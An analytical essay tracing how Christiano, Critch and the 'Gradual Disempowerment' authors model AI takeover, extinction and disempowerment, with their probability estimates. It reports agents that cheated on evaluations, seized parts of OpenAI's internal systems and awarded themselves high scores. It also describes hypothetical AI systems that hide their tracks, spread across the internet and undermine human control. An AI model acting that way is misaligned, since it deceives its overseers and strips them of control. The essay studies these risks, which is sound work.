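Christiano's 46% is the probability of an irreversible mistake of any kind, including those that have nothing to do with alignment and those that leave much of value intact. The 10% or 20% he gave AXRP, and the figure of about 10% from an earlier conversation with the research group AI Impacts, measure lost expected value, so they are not directly comparable with the 46%. The nearest equivalent in the 2023 list is the 15% or 22% for takeover, which is roughly in line with what he told AXRP. The figures provide no evidence that ChatGPT made him more worried about takeover.

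### Human feedback, timelines and government work

ChatGPT was awkward for Christiano because human feedback training, which he had researched, had helped make it usable. In a January 2023 post about the impact of that research, he stood by his reasons for doing it but said that progress in human feedback should not be treated as progress in alignment. By October 2026 he was blunter about the method's limits. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* (2026), he told reporters that it was "extremely difficult to scale" and would "probably break down at some point". His organization, the Alignment Research Center, was working on an alternative, and he put the alternative's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

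Later in 2023 he discussed takeover and timing with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he thought there was a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Asked what a good future might look like, Christiano described groups of humans continuing to compete economically and militarily, with AI systems doing more and more of the work and the fighting. People would have less and less reason to spend time on either. So he regarded the automation that troubled Critch as a normal part of both good and bad futures.

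In March 2024, Christiano gave a seminar talk at Princeton titled *Catastrophic Misalignment of Large Language Models* (Christiano, 2024). In the abstract, he again referred to two possible paths by which AI systems might try to deceive and disempower their operators, and said he would review the evidence. That year he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, his job was to design and conduct tests for abilities that matter to national security. He stayed on under the next administration, which renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

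Christiano then said little in public about takeover until the autumn of 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Wiblin, who had followed him for over a decade, introduces him by complaining that he had not published much in recent years. So there is almost no public record of how his views changed while developers were building reasoning models and the first widely used agents.

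### Christiano's account in 2026

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced that Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He remained a government adviser but agreed to recuse himself in that role from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the same day, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term", and that the industry was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

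He gave two reasons. One was that AI might soon automate AI research. Better training methods would produce more and better automated researchers, which would improve the methods again. He called the evidence very uncertain, but thought this loop might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If so, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate research within 18 months. Christiano's guess ranged from several months to several years.

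His other reason, from the 2023 talk, was that developers train agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can. In theory, this could lead the agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks. He wrote that recent incidents suggested this was "not just a theoretical possibility".

He filled in the story in November in the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), he began with the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had found that cheating was the fastest way to finish their tasks and realized that they would lose marks if the evaluators noticed. In less than a week, they controlled parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores. Christiano and Wiblin said in their summary that the episode followed almost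 the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

Christiano asked what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way. According to El Diario de Sonora, he answered that they might come to see people as the greatest obstacle and look for ways to reduce human interference. They would prefer people to be distracted and everything people trust to be hacked or manipulated. They could take control of one company, spread over the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, until people no longer had any control. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after.

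Christiano's account of the AI systems' motives has hardly changed since 2023, but the sequence of events has. In the earlier talk, AI systems already ran the world's warehouses, trading firms and police before any of them defected. In the 2026 version, they start inside an AI company and acquire what they need. This is closer to Cotra's story of a single developer than to Christiano's own 2019 story. The likely reason for the change is that if research accelerates as he fears, systems could become dangerous long before the rest of the economy has adopted them. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. That seems fair for the motives, but in February 2023 Christiano had said the most likely catastrophe would happen when AI was already widely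 deployed.

### The estimates of 2026

Christiano gave several numbers that autumn, and they measure different things.

| Date | What he estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| 9 September | The same within three years | 15% |
| November lectures | Takeover, if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
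| November lectures | Within a year, misaligned AI disrupts ordinary life through death, enslavement or collateral damage | "maybe 20 percent" |
| 16 November | Takeover within one year | nearer 10% than 1% |

Christiano's coin-flip estimate is the figure most likely to mislead, because it applied only if the industry moved faster than he expected. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) includes this condition and adds that he therefore expected the real probability to be much lower. Other reports left out the condition. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, opened by telling readers that a coin toss might be their best odds over the next year or so. Christiano had also said 50% in April 2023, for a world that made no effort to avoid takeover. The two conditions differ a little, but his view of a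 reckless world seems to have stayed about the same.

Christiano came to expect the danger sooner. In 2023 he gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, and takeover a 22% chance overall. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 3% chance of takeover by 2030. This is crude, because a world that got powerful AI so early would have had less time to prepare and so would face a higher risk of takeover. By September 2026 he put the chance of losing control within three years at 15%. In 2023 he had given the same figure for takeover by human-built systems at any time, so his overall estimate has probably risen too, though he does not seem to have published a new one.

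His one-year estimate more than doubled between September and mid-November. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year unless the industry slowed down. He said he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

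Much of the change came from mathematics, where systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of results in about a month. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano calling this "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. He asked what would happen if machine learning research advanced in the same way. He granted that it is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but said companies are also investing much more in automating it. According to Infobae, he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds within two months, and said the data deserved low confidence. He also cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. The share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to around 40% in a year.

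This is good evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but weaker evidence about what the systems will try to do. For evidence about their motives, Christiano relied mainly on the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, though he said the agents involved lacked the motive that matters most. Outsiders also cannot check all of the evidence. Christiano complained that companies hold the key information. He said that three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic examining private data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results.

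Wilkins objected that someone who believed all this would not sit on OpenAI's board. Christiano had already said in September that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it handled the challenge well. By November he was also asking companies, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms for the time being. According to Constantin, he argued that if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He wanted companies to fix their security first, which he thought would take at least several months and possibly a year. He admitted that few people shared this view.

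## Critch's production web after ChatGPT

By the autumn of 2026, Christiano expected the most likely catastrophe to begin inside an AI company, while Critch still focused on the rest of the economy. After ChatGPT, Critch retold the production web, his 2021 story of automated companies that trade among themselves until they no longer need people. By 2024 he thought humanity was more likely to die out this way than through an early loss of control. He also changed his explanation of why people would let it happen.

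### Sorting risks by who is responsible

In June 2023, Critch and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *TASRA*, short for "taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI". About two weeks earlier, scientists and executives had signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *TASRA* set out to classify every way in which AI could harm a whole society (Critch and Russell, 2023). Announcing the paper on the Alignment Forum, Critch (2023) wrote that it was partly a response to calls for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong, and warned that regular readers would find many of the ideas familiar.

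Most technical papers on catastrophe had considered one badly aligned system. Critch and Russell thought this left out harm from interactions among many systems and harm people can do with a system that works as designed. They borrowed fault tree analysis from safety engineering, in which an engineer starts from a failure and divides its possible causes with yes-or-no questions until every case is covered. They pointed out that such a scheme can be complete but useless, for example if it sorts harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They chose to ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a single group, and whether they acted deliberately. The answers suggest where to look for trouble and which policies might help.

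| Question, asked in this order | Answer | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | The production web |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | A popular advice chatbot leads whole groups of friends to quit jobs and college |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant makes its users distrust one another |
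| Did they intend harm? | No | 4. Willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system despite its employees' warnings |
| Were they acting for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization | Terrorism |
| The same question | Yes | 6. State weaponization | War or law enforcement |

The first question in Critch and Russell's taxonomy is enough to place the production web under diffusion of responsibility, because no single company, army or movement built it. Competing firms sell the software, companies in nearly every industry buy it, and each buyer replaces its managers for its own reasons. The creators never had a common intention, so it makes no sense to ask what they expected or intended as a group. Critch and Russell included diffusion of responsibility partly to cover such cases, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had missed in an earlier taxonomy by assuming that a system's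 creators want the same thing.

Critch and Russell's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell doubted that this would always be possible with more powerful and widespread AI.

The tree also covers the proxy failures in Christiano's stories. One example is an email assistant that drafts replies and privately gives the user reasons to send them. Its developers reward it whenever the user sends a draft. Nervous users send more drafts, so it learns to point out how other people might take offence, and after some years much of the population has become anxious and secretive. This counts as AI turning out worse than expected because the developers meant well. If they had known about the harm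 and continued for the money, it would be willful indifference.

### The second telling

*TASRA* includes the production web as Story 1b, with largely the same plot as the 2021 version. Competing firms sell "management assistants" that end up doing the managers' work, and one firm develops a version that writes software, including upgrades to the assistant itself. Average quality of life improves in almost every country. Companies that keep human workers on principle cannot match their rivals' prices and go out of business.

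The closed group consists of automated companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and freight, and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms can run without anything from outside the group. Each pursues a blend of profit, size, market share and social status, which its software learned by imitating human business leaders.

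Around this point the web turns from helpful to harmful, too gradually for anyone to organize against it. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. As in the 2021 version, people agree on the danger only after they have come to depend on the companies. At best, governments arrange a shutdown, and decades of hardship and perhaps famine follow. At worst, people fight the companies, or die before they can organize a defence.

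Critch and Russell summarize the story in four steps:

1. AI spread during a period when it was helping its users.
2. People gradually handed control to AI systems, because competition rewarded institutions that automated their own work and that preferred to deal with other automated companies.
3. People could not agree on when to slow down or stop, or by how much.
4. Once the automated companies formed a closed loop, they had no reason, as producers or as consumers, to protect people, and eventually they did harm.

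A firm that automates its own offices may still trade with people, but one that also prefers automated partners because they are faster will gradually stop dealing with anyone who has to wait for a human decision.

Several analogies support the individual steps. Algal blooms live on sunlight and seawater and poison swimmers as a side effect, so a system can sustain itself without people and still hurt them. People built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to regulate. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. None of these analogies shows that competition among firms would produce a closed loop. The fourth step is also still open to Christiano's 2021 objection that an aligned company would not act against its owners' interests. The companies in Story 1b are misaligned again, so the second telling doesn't answer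 him either.

### What Critch kept and dropped

The plot changed very little after ChatGPT. The 2021 version already began with an algorithm that combined language processing and planning. By June 2023 companies were selling chatbots and developers were building agents on top of them, so readers could imagine the opening more easily. The management assistants, the payments to dismissed workers, the puzzled board members and the failing oxygen supply all come from the 2021 version.

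Critch and Russell's 2023 version drops the move to digital currencies, the argument that antitrust law cannot touch companies whose goods are cheap, and the faster and slower variants of the story. In 2021 each company aimed roughly to maximize production in its own sector, whereas in 2023 the software infers its goals from the conduct of business leaders, which is closer to how developers train language models on human behaviour. Such a company would pursue many of the goals its managers visibly had, and nobody would have a strong reason to suspect it.

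The main concept of the 2021 post was the robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. The term does not appear in the 2023 discussion of diffused responsibility, though some of the idea remains in the four steps, which mention no particular company and describe a "collective tendency" towards the closed loop. The 2023 claim is weaker. A RAAP keeps its direction whichever agents carry it out, so removing one firm would change nothing, whereas diffusion of responsibility requires only that no single group is primarily to blame. The flash crash met that condition, and people still managed to undo it. The 2023 version is therefore easier to defend, but it lacks the robustness that made the 2021 version so alarming.

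### Watching the algorithmic economy

In 2021 Critch recommended, without much detail, giving individual agents better preferences and getting institutions to cooperate more. Critch and Russell go further and want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. They give lead in food as a precedent. A little lead in one meal does no noticeable harm, but over time it damages a population's mental health, and regulators deal with it because no individual could detect it.

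Checking companies one at a time would not catch a production web, because no company in it need be doing anything wrong. Critch and Russell therefore propose one or more institutions to watch what they call the algorithmic economy as a whole. These institutions would assess whether humanity could still shut that economy down or redirect it, and would look for developing closed loops. The work would need a new discipline drawing on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. As a first step, companies could report their use of computing power as they already report their use of money. Critch and Russell cite thresholds that Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, had suggested to the US Senate that April, including clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips and models with more than 100 billion parameters.

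These proposals address the later steps of the story, where officials cannot see what is happening and nobody can agree to stop it. They do less about the competition that drives the handover. Critch and Russell concede that if only some countries adopt such rules, harmful algorithms may just run in other countries. The regulators in Critch's 2021 variants failed for the same reason.

### Safety research and its users

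Critch returned to the limits of alignment in a June 2024 LessWrong essay, arguing that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and for what. Researchers therefore need a social model, an explicit idea of how companies, governments and individuals will apply their results. Methods that make AI do what people ask, such as human feedback training, also help companies release products sooner and build better tools for their own engineers. An obedient AI will also help a user who asks it to build an unsafe AI.

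Critch was glad that OpenAI had released GPT-4 to the public so quickly, because this helped people come to grips with what was happening. He also thought that developing AI earlier might be safer in some situations, because a system invented later could suddenly exploit a larger stock of computing power.

One commenter replied that when an obedient AI does damage, alignment has succeeded and something else has gone wrong. Obedience still helps on average, the commenter added, if AIs with badly specified goals are much more dangerous than AIs in the wrong hands. Others said that few alignment researchers believed the myths Critch attacked. The first commenter's reply is persuasive as far as it goes, because Critch's examples show that safety research can do harm, not that it usually does. When a sympathetic reader suggested aligning AI to human flourishing instead of obedience, Critch agreed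 with the aim but insisted that no purely technical research could be adequately checked against it without a social model. He admitted that he had no simple rule for telling which research was safe to advance.

### The 85 per cent

Four months later, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, most likely before the end of 2029. He gave it a 20% chance of arriving in 2025. He thought humanity had about a 15% chance of surviving the arrival of AGI, and divided the remaining 85% between two routes to extinction.

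| Route to extinction | Probability | When most of the risk falls | When the last people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | 28 points before 2030 | Before 2040 |
| Industrial dehumanization, after people survive the arrival of AGI | 50% | 40 points between 2030 and 2040 | Between 2040 and 2050 |

*Industrial dehumanization* is Critch's term for the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. It is what the production web does to the world, and he illustrated it with the 2021 diagram of the industries such an economy would need. People would die of pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or some combination of these. The periods in the table refer to the time when extinction becomes unavoidable, which may be years before anyone dies of it. (An early version of the post gave 44 points for the 2030s, but 80%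 of 50 is 40, the figure that now stands there.)

The second risk applies only if humanity gets through the first, so it is larger than the 50% figure suggests. Critch's numbers leave a 65% chance of getting through the arrival of AGI, and industrial dehumanization accounts for 50 of those 65 points. He therefore thought that even if humanity kept control of its first AGI systems, it would still have about a three in four chance of dying out by the middle of the century. The blurb for Doom Debates' *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* (2024), a podcast episode from that November, describes the slow route as the one he considers most likely.

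Critch cited years of AI research and more than a decade of private forecasting, rather than a model, as the basis for these figures. He said he did not expect debate to change his mind about when AGI would arrive, but he asked readers to treat the 85% as a forecast he would like them to change.

Christiano's estimates of April 2023 look far more hopeful than Critch's 85%, with 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for the death of most humans and 46% for any irreversible mistake. But Critch counts only the extinction of everyone, by about 2050, whereas Christiano counts deaths and mistakes within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete. If that AI arrived in the late 2020s, Christiano's period would end before most of the deaths that Critch attributes to industrial dehumanization. Critch's figure for deaths in that period would then be close to his 35% for loss of control, compared with Christiano's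 20%. For irreversible outcomes, the nearest comparison is between Christiano's 46% and Critch's 68% for extinction becoming irreversible before 2040. Critch is still more pessimistic, especially since his 68% covers only extinction and Christiano's 46% includes futures in which people survive, but most of the gap between 20% and 85% comes from the different periods they cover.

Christiano's takeover happens against people's wishes, whereas Critch describes his slow route as "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans".

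### People who would accept it

This consent is Critch's main addition in 2024. He uses *successionism* for the attitude of people who expect AI to lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accept machines as a successor species. Believing that AI will amount to a new form of life doesn't by itself make someone a successionist. Critch expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the dehumanization of the economy, and to gain power from it until AI systems replaced them too. People who hold this attitude for different reasons can work together without ever comparing those reasons.

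From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch concluded that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt this way. Many had told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive. But his sample consists of people he happened to meet, and people who talk about replacing humanity may not act on it when they face a real decision. His figures also cover only developers, while the story depends on successionists among company owners and lawmakers.

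Successionism fills a gap in the production web by suggesting an answer to Christiano's objection about aligned companies. The AI may obey its owners perfectly while some owners do not much care whether humanity, or even they themselves, survive. Making AI obedient would not help against such owners. Critch was glad that others were working on obedience, which he thought would reduce the 35%, but it left the 50% largely unchanged.

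The change makes the story less purely about blind competition. In the 2021 version everyone contributed to an outcome nobody wanted, whereas in the 2024 version a minority sees the outcome coming and lets it happen, and economic competition gives that minority increasing influence. Under *TASRA*'s rules, this probably still counts as diffusion of responsibility, because successionists are scattered and have no common organization, but their individual conduct is closer to willful indifference. The change also suggests another remedy, because people can argue with successionists or organize against them in ways they cannot with a market.

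### Whether loss of control would come first

One commenter doubted that a slow extinction would have time to happen. The commenter argued that AI capable of ending humanity within a decade would also make industrial dehumanization unnecessary for extinction, because weapons would by then have a great advantage over defences. Even if people solved the control problem, someone would probably use the technology, on purpose or by accident, in a way that killed everyone quickly.

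In his reply, Critch explained that the 35% includes any extinction that begins with a loss of control, even if automated industry does the killing, and that the 50% covers only worlds where no such loss occurs. He agreed with the commenter about the near term, and thought loss of control would be the most likely reason if everyone were dead by 2035. His slow route ends later, between 2040 and 2050.

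That settles the double counting but not the rest of the objection. If attackers have such an advantage, Critch's scenario works only if people avoid using it for ten or twenty years while the economy slowly turns away from them, and he did not say how they would manage this. He lists armed conflict among the ways dehumanization could kill, so he may count some of these wars in the 50%. In that case the 50% covers more than the production web, and less of it comes from the gradual loss of farmland and oxygen.

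Another commenter pointed out that people strongly opposed to extinction hold most economic and political power. If AGI took many years to push people aside, there would be time to use it to show them where things were heading and which policies would help. This is a good objection to the slow route in particular, because Critch's story depends on harm that comes too gradually for people to act against, and AI that improved public understanding would make that harm easier to act against. Better understanding would not help much if the people in a position to act were the successionists.

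### Industries that serve people

Critch proposed keeping humans in the economy as customers whom powerful industries need. He wanted humanity to act as a special interest group and achieve "regulatory capture", the influence over its own regulators that an industry can gain by lobbying. Healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment serve people rather than machines. If these industries took a sufficient share of the gains from AI over the following five years, they would have the money and the motive to lobby for policies that keep people alive. Critch himself chose to work in healthcare. According to Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch*, he had been the full-time head of the start-up Encultured AI since spring 2022, and it now does business as HealthcareAgents. Patients hire it to collect their medical records, research their questions and prepare them for appointments.

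Critch had turned to business before ChatGPT, but the public response to OpenAI's products strengthened his case for it. He thought releasing GPT-4 as a product anyone could try had done far more to make people take AGI seriously than all the earlier arguments and policy reports. He also thought people concerned about AI risk relied too much on governments and laboratories, and he wanted more of those people to start companies that grow by helping others. He still spent a day or a day and a half each week on the control problem, which he called more imminent but much less neglected than when he began working on it.

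The commenter who had raised the timing of extinction also asked how human industries could keep their influence over regulators without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't. Almost by definition, he wrote, humans must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction, and they still have it in healthcare, for example, as the final customers. He thought humanity had about a 15% chance of managing this. Another reader argued that machines can grow so much faster that any industry specific to humans will soon be tiny and easy to ignore, and that people will survive only if the machines share the benefits of their scale. If that is right, the plan depends on alignment after all. Critch's story partly supports the objection, since the firms that insist on human workers are the first to fail. His plan keeps people as customers and not as workers, but customers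 need an income, which in a fully automated economy would have to come from ownership or from the state.

### Five ways to kill everyone

The production web returned in altered form in 2025, in a paper Critch wrote with Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, for people who ask how AI could cause human extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible disasters by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether the intention lay with states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. "Omnicide" means the killing of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman note that *TASRA* had not treated omnicide explicitly.

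Their story of unintentional omnicide is the closest to the production web, and it includes dates. Language models handle business correspondence in many industries by 2026, and humanoid robots become common from 2027. People befriend the robots, some legal systems grant them rights, and in 2030 fleets of unionized robots enter the workforce as legal persons. Robots soon become the main producers and consumers, and then the majority of voters. Solar panels cover the farmland because they earn more than crops, and most of the remaining humans starve.

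In Critch and Tsimerman's story, competition still drives people out of work and off the land, but robots also outvote them. Robots have the vote partly because many people had come to think of them as friends. Companies with opaque objectives are no longer central to the plot. Critch and Tsimerman write that many people in the story accept the deaths as an inevitable side effect of progress, though nobody aims to kill. These people could include successionists, who accept extinction without setting out to cause it, but the story doesn't use the term.

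A self-sufficient machine economy also appears in two of the intentional scenarios. In one, robotics companies that mine and manufacture for themselves grow independent enough to fight their own governments. In the other, AGI systems that already rule the world secretly build an economy of robots and then harvest the remaining humans as raw material. In both, the economy no longer needs people, and they are killed deliberately. A version of Critch's 2021 "flash war" also returns, with drone fleets that retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line.

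Critch and Tsimerman offer no solutions, because someone would have to hold the power to prevent omnicide and they considered the choice of who too political for the paper. This is a retreat from *TASRA*, which included proposals for a global overseer. They also leave out extinction through falling birth rates. In discussing related work, they give one sentence to the paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without an abrupt takeover. Critch had used similar language in 2023. His first story with Russell describes people whom an algorithm wrongly marks as likely criminals, and the two wrote that all of humanity could become "disempowered" in the same way. But the 2025 taxonomy covers only killing, so it excludes outcomes in which humanity loses its influence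 and survives. Critch does not seem to have published a new overall probability in 2025 or 2026, so his latest is still the 85% he gave in October 2024.

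## Gradual disempowerment and whether it needs misaligned systems

Critch's slow route to extinction depends on companies whose software pursues opaque objectives, or on owners who do not mind if humanity ends. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argue that people could lose control of their future without such software or owners. In their scenario, AI improves a little at a time, no system tries to seize power, and each one may do roughly what its operators ask. People still lose their influence because firms and governments need them less and less.

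Christiano, by contrast, had come to see the catastrophic versions of his own gradual failure story as a form of misaligned power-seeking, because something has to stop people from correcting the AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose the ability to correct course just by becoming unnecessary. Their critics answered that, without misaligned AI, the same process would lead to a different disaster, in which a few people hold enormous power.

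### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for institutions as well as machines, to mean the degree to which a system gives people what they want. They claim that today's economies, states and cultures mostly produce outcomes people want, but that nothing guarantees this will continue. They do not claim that these systems are just.

People steer institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also steer them implicitly, by being needed. A firm that needs workers has to pay them, and other firms earn money by making what those workers want to buy. A government that needs soldiers has to avoid enraging their families. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter more than voting or boycotts, and that people overlook it because institutions have always needed them.

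If AI can do most human work more cheaply, both kinds of steering weaken. A strike achieves little when the employer can switch to machines, and a government that can raise money and an army without ordinary people loses a reason to look after them. Where institutions already reward harm, AI systems may collect those rewards more efficiently than people did. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to eventually lose any real control over resources or events, and possibly the means to stay alive.

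The argument depends on one strong assumption about technology. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complicated ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI could learn the more complicated tasks too, across nearly all mental work, leaving displaced workers no better jobs to move into. This could happen gradually.

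### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and labour has received around 60% of national income for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues infer from these figures that people do most of the work and most of the buying, so the economy largely produces what people want. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and much of their power as customers.

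Several pressures push firms in this direction. A company that insists on human oversight loses to competitors that do not. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, and few of these costs apply to AI. Once people expect machines to take over a job, they stop training for it, which makes the machines even more attractive to employers.

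Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In the mild one, people get richer while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero, and most economic activity serves ends no human cares about. In the severe one, AI systems bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people cannot afford necessities, although entertainment may still cost almost nothing.

"Gradual Disempowerment" bases its argument about culture on evolutionary theory. Ideas and customs compete for followers, and some of them harm the people who adopt them. Until now that harm has been limited, because a community whose customs are destructive enough fails and its customs disappear with it. In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave the extreme example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he put it, believed in no violence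 and no sex. No Cathars remain. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep a harmful idea going without healthy human followers.

The paper's real-life example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney shows that human attention can help a pattern spread between models. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that it did little damage, so the case doesn't show how harmful such patterns might become.

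Following the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues treat governments' dependence on citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers as a major reason why states became more responsive. States needed educated workers and willing armies, so they built schools and extended political rights. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, and crowds can revolt. They argue that AI could supply the revenue and policing instead, and could help a government predict unrest and stop it early.

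Kulveit and colleagues also point to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their people. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the closest present-day comparison may be Saudi Arabia, where many relatives of the princes have comfortable make-work jobs and very little political influence.

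Rentier states are the best evidence in the paper, because they are real governments that need their citizens less than others do. But humans still rule them, so they show a loss of accountability rather than a loss of human control. The comparison also depends on whether the money arrives before strong institutions do. Norway built its institutions before it became a major oil exporter, and it remained a democracy. Most rich countries would also have established institutions when advanced AI arrived.

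### Repairs that move the problem

The three systems can correct one another, as when governments regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes.

Fixing one weakness may also create another. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would replace lost wages, but it would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them. If officials regulate AI-made culture to protect the public, they gain power over what the public hears. If a country gives voters more direct control, its policies become more vulnerable to AI's influence on voters' opinions.

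This is the most original part of the paper and also the least precise. Each connection can work in either direction, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate which direction is stronger. One critic asked why the three systems, which start out serving people fairly well, would not keep each other doing so. A co-author answered that they could just as easily go wrong together, which shows that the danger is possible but not how likely it is.

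### What Kulveit and colleagues kept from Christiano and Critch

Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's 2019 post for the point that AI would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise. They also list it among their forerunners, saying that Christiano considers sudden disempowerment unlikely. That description fits Part I of the post, which describes a slow decline caused by poor measures. It fits Part II less well, since that part ends with many systems failing at once.

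*Gradual Disempowerment* cites Critch's 2023 paper with Russell and his 2024 post on industrial dehumanization, but not his 2021 post that introduced the production web. It says that one of the categories in the 2023 paper matches its own concern. It also agrees with Critch that competition drives the handover to AI, that people may fail to agree on when to stop, and that aligning individual systems is not enough.

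The paper drops the premise that training produces influence-seeking systems and the problem of telling them apart from safe ones. It also drops the shock that sets off a correlated failure. It keeps proxy failure, but the poor measures are ones society already uses, such as profit, clicks and national power, rather than ones a machine learns to pursue, as in Christiano's stories. A perfectly obedient machine can pursue these existing measures for its owner. Duvenaud gives the example of someone who makes short videos and knows they waste viewers' time. Giving every video maker an aligned AI assistant would not change what the market pays for.

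In principle, a government could shut down a production web, and the public could demand that it do so. Kulveit and colleagues also extend Critch's story by trying to explain why neither would be able to by the time it mattered.

### The charge that only misalignment or oligarchy is left

The most detailed criticism is a set of rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Commenters address the author as Tom, and he is almost certainly Tom Davidson, who had discussed AI-assisted coups with Wiblin earlier in 2025. He likes the argument about culture, and agrees that competition could cost most people their influence. But he doubts that everyone would lose control unless AI were misaligned. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

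1. If AI systems are badly misaligned, they may seek power, and the danger is the familiar one of an AI takeover.
2. If developers have solved alignment, the people who run governments and AI companies can have truthful and extremely capable advisers, who would warn them before they lost control.
3. Those people are few, perhaps dozens in a handful of countries and companies. They have wealth, legal authority and strong selfish reasons to cooperate.
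4. They would therefore keep control, even if everyone else lost it.

Davidson accepts that some scenarios could disempower everyone even if developers solved alignment. He guesses they are about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Several other readers of the paper also expected the process to end with a small group of people in charge.

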